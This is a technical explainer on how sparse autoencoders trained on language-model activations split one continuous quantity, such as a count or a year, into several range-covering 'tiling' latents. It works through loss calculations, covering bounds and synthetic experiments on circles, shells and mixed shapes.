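# How sparse autoencoders split one continuous quantity into several latents, each covering a range of values

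## How a sparse autoencoder records an amount

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to find out what the larger network represents. For every word or word fragment a language model processes, each layer computes a long list of numbers called the activation vector. The individual numbers rarely mean much. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more properties than it has units, so each property gets a direction in the space of activations rather than its own unit. To recover those directions, an SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of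 a few vectors from a large set called the dictionary.

This works most simply for properties that are either present or absent, such as whether a passage is in Korean. Many other properties come in amounts, such as a temperature, a year or the number of characters so far in a line of text. Trained SAEs often represent such a quantity with several units, each active over one range of values and inactive elsewhere, rather than with a single unit whose activation rises with the quantity. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) call this tiling in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*.

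### Encoder, decoder and loss

Early papers used the word "feature" both for the units of an SAE and for the properties that the network represents. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a public release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, calls the units latents and keeps "feature" for the network's own properties. This distinction is necessary for amounts because one feature may have several latents.

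Write x for the activation vector. The encoder turns it into a list f of latent activations:

f = σ(Wx + b)

Each row of the matrix W belongs to one latent. The latent takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, adds its own offset from b and passes the result through the activation function σ, which leaves no activation negative and sets most of them to zero. The decoder then adds up one vector for each active latent:

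x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Here dᵢ is the decoder vector of latent i, which has length 1, m is the number of latents, and c is a constant offset. A latent can vary how much of its decoder vector it adds to the reconstruction x̂, but not the vector's direction. Most of the difficulty in recording amounts comes from this restriction.

Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

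The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty S, weighted by λ. S is usually either L0, the number of latents active on the input, or L1, the sum of their activations.

Three training methods are common. Bricken and colleagues used the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, together with an L1 penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that L1 is an imperfect approximation of L0 and pulls every positive activation towards zero. They used TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations on each input, and trained on reconstruction error alone. Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a learned threshold and the full value above it, with an L0 penalty.

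The training recipe slightly affects how a latent records an amount. L1 tends to make the recorded amount somewhat too low, and JumpReLU sets any amount below the threshold to zero. These effects distort a single latent's scale without splitting it into separate ranges.

The loss also has no term for interpretability. It favours accurate reconstructions from few latents, so a dictionary can score well while being useless to a reader. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that activates only one latent per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by filling the space densely with latents, but it would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Such an SAE would have a separate latent for every amount of a continuous quantity.

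### Three codes for one quantity

A hypothetical language model processes notices about electronic devices and internally represents the battery charge each notice mentions, from 0 to 100 per cent. An SAE might record that charge in at least three ways.

| Text | One graded latent | Tiling latents A, B, C | Cumulative latents P, Q, R, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| No battery mentioned | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
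| Charge 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Charge 25 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0, 0 |
| Charge 50 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0 |
| Charge 75 | 0.75 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0 |
| Charge 100 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

The graded latent is ideal for interpreting the network because a single latent represents the whole quantity, and its activation is proportional to the charge. In the tiling code, latent A peaks when the battery is empty, B when it is half full and C when it is full, and neighbouring latents are both active at the values in between. Reading the charge takes more than one latent. For example, B has an activation of 0.5 at a charge of either 25 or 75, and the activation of A or C shows which is correct. In the cumulative code, the latents switch on at charges of 25, 50, 75 and 100 and stay on at higher charges, so the number of active latents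 shows how many of these levels the charge has reached.

These codes rank differently on the two sparsity measures. At a charge of 75, the graded code has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 0.75. The cumulative code has an L0 of 3 and the same L1, and the tiling code has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 1.

In both tiling and the cumulative code, new latents come on as the charge rises, but the earlier ones go off again only in tiling. Researchers can tell the two apart with a tuning curve, which plots a latent's mean activation against the value of the variable. A graded latent gives a ramp, a cumulative latent gives a step, and tiling latents give a row of hills that overlap at the foot. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found ten tiling latents for the number of characters in a line. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*,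 plotted localised, overlapping curves for years in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They borrow the term "tuning curve" from neuroscience, where it describes nerve cells that respond to a restricted range of a stimulus.

### Length and angle

Whether one latent could carry the battery charge depends on how the network stores it. In a July 2024 essay for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah corrected his team's earlier definition, which called a representation linear if features correspond to directions. He wrote that this wording conflated two claims, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He kept only the second as the definition, and it requires two properties. The first is composition as addition, meaning that the vectors of features present together add up. The second is intensity as scaling, meaning that a feature that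 is present more strongly contributes a longer vector in the same direction.

A fixed meaning, such as "Tuesday", therefore lies on a ray, a half-line from the origin (up to a constant offset). Moving outwards along the ray makes the feature more intense without changing its meaning, which changes only when the vector's angle does. A feature that can take many values is a family of rays whose directions trace out a curve or surface, called the feature manifold. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the seven days of the week in order around a circle in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Olah said he was not at all confident that his definitions would last, but later work has relied on them a good deal.

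The battery's contribution to the activation vector is a·u(v), where v is the charge, u(v) is a vector of length 1 whose direction may depend on v, and a is the intensity. People use "magnitude" for both a and v, which causes confusion. The intensity a is how strongly the feature is present, while the value v is the amount the text is about. If a notice emphatically mentions a nearly flat battery, a is large and v is small.

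A network can store the charge v as length, as angle, or as both. If it uses length, u stays fixed and a grows with v. If it uses angle, u(v) turns as v changes, and a is free to represent something else. Along any straight line that misses the origin, the vector's angle and length change together. Storing v purely as length has two drawbacks. A battery at zero and no battery at all give the same code, as the first two rows of the table show, and intensity cannot be represented separately, since a faint "full" would be identical to a firm "half full". Storing v as angle avoids these problems. For the character count, Gurnee and colleagues read the model's estimate from the nearest point on a curve, and its confidence in that estimate from the length of the vector.

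Bhalla and colleagues treat the ray as a special case of a manifold, in which every value is a multiple of a fixed direction. A single latent can represent a ray exactly, because a latent scales a fixed vector, and adding a second would not lower the sparsity penalty. A single latent cannot represent a curve, but several together can, in two ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the curve, and the same latents are active for every value, with only their proportions changing. In tiling, each latent covers its own range of values. Their paper divides tiling into shattering, in which the ranges hardly overlap, and dilution, in which many redundant latents overlap and no compact group accounts for the whole curve.

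Before the activation function, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the entries of x for each latent. If the charge changes only the length of a vector along one ray, that sum can only steadily rise or fall as the charge increases. In this case, a ReLU or JumpReLU latent can produce a ramp or something close to a step, but it can't rise from zero and then fall back to zero. If such a latent rises and falls this way, the vector's direction probably changes with the charge too. TopK SAEs are an exception, because they also set a latent to zero whenever k others are larger.

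### Feature splitting and absorption

Tiling is easily mistaken for either of two older terms in the SAE literature for mismatches between latents and features. In feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues described in 2023, several narrower latents replace one, typically when researchers train wider SAEs on the same network. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a latent for mathematics that is replaced by one for algebra and another for geometry.

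Absorption is a failure in which a general latent stops firing on certain inputs because a more specific latent represents its direction there. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs that fires fairly reliably on words beginning with S but doesn't fire on the word "short". A latent for "short" fires instead. Its decoder vector contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction. The sparsity term causes this because every "short" starts with S, so one latent can represent both facts, and one active latent is penalized less than two.

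Splitting can produce latents for separate kinds, such as algebra and geometry, with no need for a halfway point between them. Tiling latents have an order, and a mixture of two neighbours represents a value in between. Splitting is also a comparison between two dictionaries, while tiling is an arrangement within one. The two can occur together. For example, a wider SAE might replace a latent for charges below 50 with one for the lowest quarter of the range and one for the next, producing a finer tiling. Absorption requires a general latent that fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover. In a clean tiling, no latent covers the whole range, and a charge of 25 does not imply a charge of 50 in the way that "short" implies an initial S.

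The cumulative code makes that last distinction somewhat less clear, because "at least 75" does imply "at least 50". If a network really had separate features for such thresholds, the mechanism that Chanin and colleagues describe could stop the lower latents from firing whenever a higher one fired, leaving a set of latents that each cover one range. This would be hard to distinguish from a tiled curve using the tuning curves alone.

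In an essay for Anthropic, Olah suggests continuity as a sign that something is a feature manifold rather than a collection of one-dimensional features that tend to occur together. If a network represents "midnight on Tuesday" at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some reason to believe in a curve. Gurnee and colleagues accept both descriptions of the character count, as a family of discrete features and as one curved line. But the two descriptions imply different roles for the SAE. Tiling might be an artefact of the SAE, if the network keeps a quantity on a single ray and the SAE cuts it into ranges anyway. Or tiling might follow the shape of the network's own representation, if the network bends the quantity round a curve and each latent approximates a short stretch of it. In that case the dictionary would determine the number of latents, but the curve would already be in the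 network.

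## Theory: when a sparsity objective rewards splitting

Training adjusts an SAE to lower its loss, so splitting needs an explanation in terms of the loss. Splitting usually lowers the loss when the quantity changes a vector's direction as well as its length, though some encoders can't compute the code that the loss favours. If the quantity changes only the length, splitting doesn't lower the loss, with one small exception.

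### A straight ray

Suppose a network stores an amount m as the vector m·v, where v has length 1, and one latent has v as its decoder vector. If that latent has activation a, the loss on this input under an L1 penalty is

(m − a)² + λa

Setting the derivative to zero gives a = m − λ/2 for any m above λ/2, and the loss is then λm − λ²/4. With m = 5 and λ = 0.4, the activation is 4.8 and the loss is 1.96. This derivation uses basic calculus and isn't taken from a published paper.

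The L1 penalty neither rewards nor penalizes adding latents with the same decoder vector, because the reconstruction and the penalty both depend only on the sum of their activations. Five latents with an activation of 0.96 each also give a loss of 1.96, as would a hundred latents whose activations sum to 4.8.

An L0 penalty favors one latent over two that are active together. If the penalty is 0.4 per active latent, the total is 0.4 for one latent that reconstructs the vector perfectly and 0.8 for two that each supply part of the reconstruction. But the L0 penalty doesn't increase when two co-linear latents split the quantity by range, one active for small amounts and the other for large ones, because only one is active at a time. TopK has no penalty term, so a duplicate latent adds nothing to the loss on an input with slots to spare. Otherwise, the duplicate takes a slot that another feature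 could have used.

None of these rules rewards splitting a ray, and with ReLU latents, L1's indifference leaves very little room for it. Each latent's activation is zero up to some point and rises linearly from there, so a sum of these activations can get steeper as m grows but never shallower. The total that minimises the loss, m − λ/2, has a constant slope, so no latent can switch on at a higher m than the others. All the co-linear latents therefore have to switch on at the same m and keep fixed shares of the total. They are redundant copies whose tuning curves have the same shape, and they don't divide the quantity into ranges.

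The calculation left the decoder's constant offset c at zero. With a nonzero offset, L1 can reward splitting a ray in two, but only for a quantity present on nearly every input, such as a token's position in the text. The SAE can move the offset to the middle of the ray and use two latents with opposite decoder vectors, one for amounts above the middle and one for amounts below. If m is spread evenly between 0 and 10, this cuts the mean L1 from about 5 to about 2.5. It doesn't help with a quantity that most inputs lack, because each of those inputs would then need a correction back to zero. The best offset is close to the median amount, which is zero for anything present on fewer than half the inputs.

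### Half-lines and bands

Along any straight line x = p + m·q, a latent with encoder weights w and offset b computes, before its activation function,

(w·p + b) + m(w·q)

which is a constant plus a multiple of m. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active wherever this sum exceeds a fixed level, which means for every m above some point, for every m below some point, for all m or for none. No choice of weights gives a latent that is active only between 4 and 6.

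A ReLU or JumpReLU latent can cover a middle band of m values only if the vector's path bends as m changes. A straight path isn't enough, even when it misses the origin and the vector's direction therefore changes with m.

This argument rests on a published result about encoders in general. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent's receptive field as the set of inputs on which it is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the paper finds that this set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A straight line can cross a flat boundary only once. The paper treats this as an architectural assumption that flat boundaries can separate the network's concepts from one another, and it lists concepts that differ in magnitude among the cases where the assumption can fail.

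At most two ReLU latents can therefore have separate ranges along a straight line. Each is active on a half-line, and two half-lines that don't overlap must run in opposite directions, so a third would overlap one of them. A straight line and a ReLU are therefore not enough to produce ten latents whose activations each rise and fall over a different range.

If inputs lie along a curve, that curvature is enough to let a latent respond to only a limited range of them. For example, vectors of length 5 that point in different directions in a plane have their tips on a circle. If a latent has an encoder vector of length 10 and an offset of −45, it computes 50·cos δ − 45 for an input at angle δ from the encoder vector. This value is 5 when the two line up, zero at 26 degrees and negative beyond that. The boundary where it reaches zero is a straight line that cuts an arc off the circle, so the latent's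 tuning curve is a hill 52 degrees wide.

The hill has this shape only if the vectors' length stays at 5. If the feature is less intense and the vectors have length 4, the latent never fires, and at length 10 it fires up to 63 degrees on either side. A ReLU latent can therefore select a range of angles, but the range widens as the intensity increases.

A second direction that inhibits the latent can also produce a band. Suppose the network stores m along v and, above m = 5, also adds m − 5 along a perpendicular direction u, perhaps because some other feature tends to accompany large amounts. A latent that adds the v component and subtracts twice the u component computes m up to 5 and 10 − m above that, so it rises and then falls. It peaks at m = 5 because the path turns a corner there. If the u component grew in proportion to m from the start, the path would be straight and the latent's sum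 would have no peak.

Competition between latents is the third route to splitting, and it works even on a ray. In a TopK SAE that keeps only one latent, two latents might compute m − 1 and 2m − 5. Neither is positive below m = 1, and both equal 3 at m = 4. Between 1 and 4 the first latent is larger, so it is the one kept. Above 4 the second is larger and replaces it. The first latent's tuning curve therefore rises from zero to 3 and then drops back to zero.

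The ranking changes with m only because of the offsets of −1 and −5. Without offsets, doubling m would double what every latent computes, so the ranking would stay the same along a ray. Hindupur and colleagues accordingly describe TopK as separating concepts by angle. The two latents also give a higher loss than a single latent without an offset, which would reconstruct every amount correctly, whereas they would reconstruct an amount of 3 as 2 and an amount of 10 as 15.

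### Presence and degree together

Networks may store the presence of something and its degree in separate directions. In the battery example, suppose any mention of a battery adds 3 units along a presence direction, and its charge adds m units along a perpendicular degree direction, where m ranges from 0 (empty) to 4 (full). A full battery is then the vector (3, 4).

An interpreter would probably want one latent for each direction. At full charge, those two latents have activations of 3 and 4, so L1 is 7 and L0 is 2. A single latent whose decoder vector points at (3, 4) reconstructs the same vector with an activation of 5, so L1 is 5 and L0 is 1. At λ = 0.4, with shrinkage included, the L1 loss is 2.72 for the pair and 1.96 for the single latent. For the same reason, the loss is lower if the slightly lower charge at (3, 3) also has its own latent. Each of these dedicated latents gives the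 lowest loss at its own charge, even though they look like redundant copies, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between their decoder vectors.

The general reason is the triangle inequality. Because decoder vectors have length 1, the sum of the activations can't be smaller than the length of the vector they reconstruct. The two are equal only when every active latent points in the same direction. On a ray, one latent reaches this minimum for every amount, but once the angle varies, reaching the minimum requires a separate latent for each angle.

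The savings shrink quickly, though. The next table gives values calculated with trigonometry for latents spaced evenly around a full circle. The third column assumes that the two nearest latents reconstruct each vector exactly, and the last column assumes that only the nearest latent is active.

| Latents round the circle | Angle between neighbours | Mean L1 divided by the vector's length | Largest error divided by the vector's length |
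|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 1.003 | 0.10 |

Going from four latents to eight removes most of the excess L1, so adding more helps little. This fits Michaud and colleagues' finding that tiling a circle only slightly lowered the loss of ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. If only one latent can be active, each doubling of the number of latents just halves the error, so finer tiling remains useful for longer.

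An L0 penalty lies between these cases. With vectors of length 5 and a penalty of 0.4 per active latent, activating a second latent lowers the loss only if the first points more than about 7 degrees away from the vector. About 25 latents around the circle would be enough to keep L0 at 1 everywhere. Adding more latents would still reduce the error, but by less and less.

The best spacing is also uneven when some values are more common than others. Both the excess L1 and the squared error from a single latent grow with the square of the gap between neighbouring latents. If the SAE has a fixed number of latents to place along the curve, their best density is proportional to the cube root of how common each value is, a known result in the theory of rounding signals to discrete levels. For example, latents would be twice as close together where values are eight times as common.

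The sparsity penalty counts only active latents, so a latent that covers a narrow range of values adds nothing to the penalty on the many inputs outside that range. Its only drawback is that the SAE can't use it for another feature.

Whether an SAE can achieve these reductions depends on its encoder. The battery vectors (3, m) lie on a straight line, so a ReLU latent can't fire only for mid-range charges, but it can cover one end of the range. If one latent points at (3, 0) and another at (3, 4), activations of 3 − 3m/4 and 5m/4 respectively reconstruct the vector at charge m exactly. Both activations are linear in m, so ReLU latents can compute them, and both are zero when the text mentions no battery. Their sum is 3 + m/2, compared with 3 + m for the presence and degree latents.

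L1 therefore favours replacing a "battery" latent and a "charge" latent with a "nearly empty" latent and a "nearly full" latent, which fade into each other across the range. An exact code can't include a third latent between them, because its activation would have to rise and then fall along the line, which is impossible for a ReLU latent. An L0 penalty doesn't favour the swap in general, because both pairs use two latents at every charge between the ends. A JumpReLU SAE could bring L0 down to 1 with a low latent and a high latent that never overlap. But the low latent's activation would have to fall, or at best stay almost flat, as the charge rose towards the switching point, so it could hardly record differences between the charges it covered.

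There is some evidence that sparsity methods other than L1 also reward merging presence with degree. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) studies BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the total number of active latents across a batch rather than the number for each input. When that number is too small, the SAE mixes correlated features because doing so improves reconstruction. Presence and degree are correlated in this sense because a text can't give a battery's charge without mentioning a battery. The paper also finds that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents. However, it studies the mixing of features rather than ranges of a quantity, and allowing too many active latents also produces mixed latents.

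### How many latents a feature with several dimensions needs

The circle is the simplest case of a more general result. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a feature that occupies d dimensions of the activation space, with d at least 2. Its vectors have length t and fill at least a patch of the sphere of that radius. The SAE has N decoder vectors and may combine at most k of them on any one input. If every vector has to come out with an error of at most ε, and k is smaller than d, then

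N ≥ C·(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C depends on d, k and the size of the patch, but not on ε. Once k reaches d, the bound disappears, because d latents that span the feature's dimensions can reconstruct all of it exactly.

The proof compares areas. Any k decoder vectors span a flat space of at most k dimensions. The points of the sphere within ε of that space form a band whose area shrinks in proportion to (ε/t)^(d − k). N decoder vectors form at most k·N^k groups of up to k vectors, and the bands of these groups must together cover the patch. N^k must therefore grow at least as fast as (t/ε)^(d − k), and taking the kth root gives the bound.

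For a circle with one active latent, d = 2 and k = 1, so the number of latents grows in proportion to t/ε. If activations could be negative, each decoder vector would also cover the opposite side of the circle. Covering the circle would then take at least 16 decoder vectors for an error of at most 10 per cent of the vector's length, and 158 for an error of at most 1 per cent. SAE activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least 32 and 315 respectively.

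In three dimensions with one active latent, the exponent is 2, so a tolerance ten times as tight takes about a hundred times as many latents. With two active latents, the exponent falls to 1/2, and the same change takes only about three times as many. Dalili and Mahdavi also extend the bound to inputs that contain other features and noise. The bound still holds but is looser, because ε is replaced by ε + μst + η, where s is the number of active features, μ is the largest overlap between two features' directions and η is the maximum size of the noise.

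They emphasise that the number of latents grows exponentially with d, but this doesn't hold for most graded variables. A count or a position has only one degree of freedom, so it traces a curve, and in three or more dimensions a curve doesn't fill any patch of the sphere. The number of single latents needed to cover the curve is roughly proportional to its length divided by the tolerance, regardless of how many dimensions it spans. One of their illustrations, a helix, is such a curve. The exponential bound applies to features that vary in several independent ways, as a colour varies in hue and lightness.

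An SAE sets or penalises a total budget for the whole input, so the budget k available to one feature depends on how much the others use. Dalili and Mahdavi tested the effect of a smaller total in TopK SAEs on synthetic activations with known features. For each feature, they counted the latents that accounted for 90 per cent of the contributions to its dimensions, measured by squared length. When they cut the number of active latents per input from 64 to 32, the count rose from about 32 to about 647 for a 16-dimensional feature but stayed near 8 for a 4-dimensional one. Reconstruction also got worse, so spreading the feature over more latents didn't make up for the smaller budget. Still, the experiment shows the predicted pressure towards splitting in an SAE with no L1 penalty, and the effect appears first in the feature with more dimensions.

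### Why L1 favours directions it does not need

The covering bound does not apply when the SAE can use d active latents for the feature. A second theorem by Dalili and Mahdavi covers that case for L1. They start from a dictionary that already spans the feature with d perpendicular decoder vectors and show that adding one more direction still lowers the average loss. Their loss uses half the squared error, so a λ of 0.2 in their formulas matches 0.4 in the calculations above. They also allow negative activations, which an SAE would need pairs of opposite latents to represent.

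The extra saving comes from L1's shrinkage. With perpendicular decoder vectors, the best code reduces the size of each coordinate by λ and sets any coordinate smaller than λ to zero. When all d coordinates are larger than λ, the reconstruction is off by exactly λ in each, so the residual has length λ√d and points along a diagonal.

Let c be the list of coordinates of a new decoder vector of length 1, and write ‖c‖₁ for the sum of their sizes. If the signs of c agree with those of the input, the residual has a component of λ‖c‖₁ along the new vector. Activating a latent lowers the loss when this component is larger than λ, so it helps whenever ‖c‖₁ exceeds 1. That is true of every vector of length 1 except the original decoder vectors and their opposites. The average loss then falls by at least

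(λ²/2)·(‖c‖₁ − 1)²·P

where P is the probability that an input has the right signs and that all its coordinates are larger than λ. The theorem requires λ to be less than t/√d, which guarantees that such inputs exist. Every nonzero coordinate of c fixes one more sign and halves P, so the guaranteed saving can become very small for features with many dimensions.

In an example with d = 2, t = 5 and λ = 0.2, the vector halfway between the two decoder vectors is about (3.54, 3.54). For this vector, the two latents have activations of 3.34 each, and the loss is 1.374. A new latent on the diagonal has ‖c‖₁ = √2 ≈ 1.41. If the original activations stay the same, the new latent's best activation is 0.083, which lowers the loss by 0.0034. P is about 0.24, so the theorem guarantees that the average loss, which is about 1.23, falls by at least about 0.0008.

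The theorem guarantees that the loss falls, but the actual reduction is much larger than the guaranteed one. The proof leaves the original activations unchanged, although the new latent could replace them. For the halfway vector, using only a diagonal latent, with an activation of 4.8, lowers the loss by 0.39 to 0.98. The proof also counts the reduction in only one quadrant of the circle, although the new latent can lower the loss just as much in the opposite quadrant with a negative activation. Re-optimising all the activations lowers the loss by about 0.10 on average over the whole circle, some 120 times the guaranteed amount.

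The formula gives a saving of zero when d = 1, because the only unit vectors are then v and −v, and ‖c‖₁ is exactly 1 for both. This agrees with the calculation for the ray.

On a ray, adding a duplicate latent doesn't raise the loss or create a way to lower it. But for d of 2 or more, Dalili and Mahdavi show that a dictionary made up of the perpendicular vectors and copies of them is not at a local minimum. Rotating one of the copies towards the diagonal, even by an arbitrarily small amount, lowers the average loss. Training can therefore lower the loss by turning spare latents that start out as copies into separate, nearly collinear latents.

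The theorem covers only L1 penalties, not JumpReLU with an L0 penalty or TopK. It concerns one feature whose vectors are spread uniformly over a whole sphere, which excludes a count with a first and a last value. It also assumes the best possible activations for every input. A trained encoder computes each latent's activation from one weighted sum, and the battery example shows that the result can fall far short of the best code. The proofs show that the compact dictionary can be improved. They don't show that training ends in a tiling, although one version of the paper's abstract claims that descent drives any trained dictionary into the exponential regime of the covering bound.

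A theorem from Bhalla and colleagues appears to count against splitting, because it gives conditions under which a small, fixed group of latents captures a whole manifold. If the manifold lies in a flat space of k dimensions, k of the latents must span that space, the reconstruction must be good, and the cosine similarity between any two decoder vectors in the dictionary, ignoring sign, must be below 1/(2k − 1). That limit is a third for a circle and about 0.09 for a curve that needs six dimensions. Under these conditions, an idealised sparse decoder captures the manifold with an error of the order of λ. Bhalla and colleagues discuss the gap between this idealised decoder and a trained encoder.

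The two theorems are compatible because Bhalla and colleagues assume a fixed dictionary with no nearly collinear decoder vectors, while Dalili and Mahdavi let the dictionary change. Adding the diagonal latent in the worked case lowers the L1 loss, but its cosine similarity with each of the original two latents is 0.71, well above a third, so the dictionary no longer meets the condition for guaranteed capture.

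## Experiments on synthetic data with a known variable

The calculations above identify codes with a low loss, but they don't show that training produces them. This is hard to check in a language model, because nobody knows in advance which quantities the model represents or what shape each one takes. So researchers also generate activation vectors from a variable they choose, train an SAE on them and compare its latents with the variable.

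### Hollow circles and spheres

Michaud and colleagues first trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty to reconstruct points on a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. In SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents, the decoder vectors spread out around the circle and each latent fired on one arc. The arcs got shorter as the SAE got wider. The loss also kept falling slightly, and levelled off only after the SAE used dozens of latents for the circle.

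A circle doesn't leave much room for improvement. At λ = 0.1, the value Michaud and colleagues used when they compared shapes, four latents at right angles can reach a mean loss of about 0.122, and no number of latents can bring it below 0.0975. Tiling can therefore save about a fifth of the loss at most. (These two figures follow from the L1 formula for a ray and don't come from the paper.)

Higher-dimensional spheres leave more room for the loss to fall, because a code with perpendicular latents has to combine more of them to reach each point, which raises its L1. In eight dimensions the same two figures are about 0.21 and 0.0975. The trained SAEs achieved part of this possible reduction. On the higher-dimensional hollow spheres, their loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, it fell roughly as the number of latents to the power −0.05, so going from 100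 latents to 10,000 removed about a fifth of the loss. From Dalili and Mahdavi's covering bound, one would expect a slow, continuing decline like this for a feature with several dimensions. The circle is a better guide for a count or a position, and it suggests dozens of latents rather than thousands.

When the data contain more than one curve, each tiling latent can also cover part of only one of them. In an earlier experiment, Engels and colleagues placed two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 64 latents. The latents formed two clusters, one for each plane, and each cluster alone could reconstruct its circle almost exactly.

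The effect also occurs outside language models. *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder* (2024), a computational neuroscience paper, reports that sparse autoencoders trained on images from simulated environments divide the continuous space of images into patches, each covered by different units. It also reports that units with little overlap in activity can have similar decoder weights, as units covering neighbouring parts of a curve would.

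### Vectors of varying length

The main evidence against widespread tiling comes from the same paper as the tiled circle. Michaud and colleagues repeated their experiment with points whose distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, which turns a circle into a broad ring and a hollow sphere into a thick shell. The loss stopped falling once the SAE had about two latents per dimension, or four for the ring. They think these SAEs learned a basis for the space, with one latent for the positive direction of each axis and another for the negative direction.

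Michaud and colleagues consider the thick shell more realistic than the hollow one, because a feature's intensity normally varies, and Engels and colleagues had seen such variation in real models. Michaud and colleagues call the result arguably their most important observation, because it suggests that tiling may not use up many latents in practice.

JumpReLU SAEs levelled off at the same point. This is weaker evidence about L0 penalties than it seems, because Michaud and colleagues trained these SAEs with a substitute for L0 based on the function tanh, which rises steeply and then flattens out. In its usual form, the penalty on a latent with activation f is λ·tanh(cf), and they set λ to 1 and c to 0.1. For the activations needed to reconstruct vectors of length 2 or less, tanh(0.1f) is within about 2 per cent of 0.1f, so the penalty was practically an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1. An SAE with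 a penalty closer to a true count of active latents might behave differently.

A likely reason that variation in length would stop an SAE from tiling is that, as described earlier, a latent with a fixed threshold covers a wider range of angles as the vectors get longer. This explanation isn't from the paper. The table shows the widest angle from the encoder vector at which the latent still fires, for an encoder vector of length 1 and four different thresholds.

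| Threshold | Points of length 0.5 | Points of length 1 | Points of length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 90° | 90° |
| 0.45 | 26° | 63° | 77° |
| 0.9 | never fires | 26° | 63° |
| 1.8 | never fires | never fires | 26° |

When vector lengths vary fourfold, a threshold of 0.45 picks out a narrow range of angles among the shortest vectors but most of a half-circle among the longest. Giving each length its own set of latents doesn't keep the ranges narrow, because a long vector also exceeds the thresholds meant for short ones.

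A latent covers the same range of angles for points of every length only if its threshold is zero, and it then covers half the circle. Extra latents of this kind bring no benefit. Suppose that the points lie evenly in all directions of a d-dimensional space and that latents with zero thresholds reconstruct every point exactly. Write sᵢ for the length of latent i's encoder vector. Averaged over all directions, latent i supplies at most a fraction sᵢ/(2d) of a point's length, so the lengths sᵢ must add up to at least 2d. The mean L1 is proportional to this sum. A basis of 2d latents with encoder vectors of length 1 reaches the minimum sum of 2d, so no larger set can have a lower L1. The trained SAEs also levelled off at 2d latents.

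If this explanation is right, the limit comes from the encoder and not the loss. A finer tiling would still have a lower L1 at every length if something could compute its activations. The argument doesn't rule out small gains from latents with thresholds slightly above zero, and it doesn't apply to TopK. Without offsets, TopK ranks latents by angle, so it can keep the same narrow range at every length. Michaud and colleagues report results only for ReLU and JumpReLU.

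Their shapes are also all centred on the origin, which may matter a good deal. Suppose instead that a feature adds a fixed component whenever it is present, as the battery did in the earlier example, and that its vectors are a·(1, cos θ, sin θ), where a is the intensity and θ the value. A latent with encoder vector (−0.9, cos φ, sin φ) and no offset then computes

a·(cos(θ − φ) − 0.9)

which is positive whenever θ is within 26 degrees of φ, whatever the intensity. The presence component acts as a threshold that grows with the feature, so even a ReLU SAE could tile this curve while its length varied. Nobody seems to have run that experiment. Until someone does, the thick-shell result is good evidence about features whose directions surround the origin and weaker evidence about features that share a common component.

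Michaud and colleagues also say they are unsure how SAEs scale on curves that have only one degree of freedom but bend through many dimensions.

### Mixtures of shapes

A real activation vector contains many features at once, so the latents for one feature compete with the latents for all the others. Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic data with this property. They used eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (a rolled-up sheet), helices, flat disks and straight line segments. They placed six copies of each in a 128-dimensional space at random orientations, making 48 shapes. Each training vector was the sum of one random point from each of four shapes, plus a small amount of noise. They centred every shape on the origin and scaled it to the same average size so that large shapes wouldn't dominate the loss.

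They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these vectors, using nine values of k between 3 and 25. They wanted to distinguish global capture, in which one small group of latents represents the whole shape, from two forms of local tiling, in which latents cover patches of it. The patches are separate in shattering, but overlapping and redundant in dilution. In dilution, the total number of latents is often around ten times the shape's dimension.

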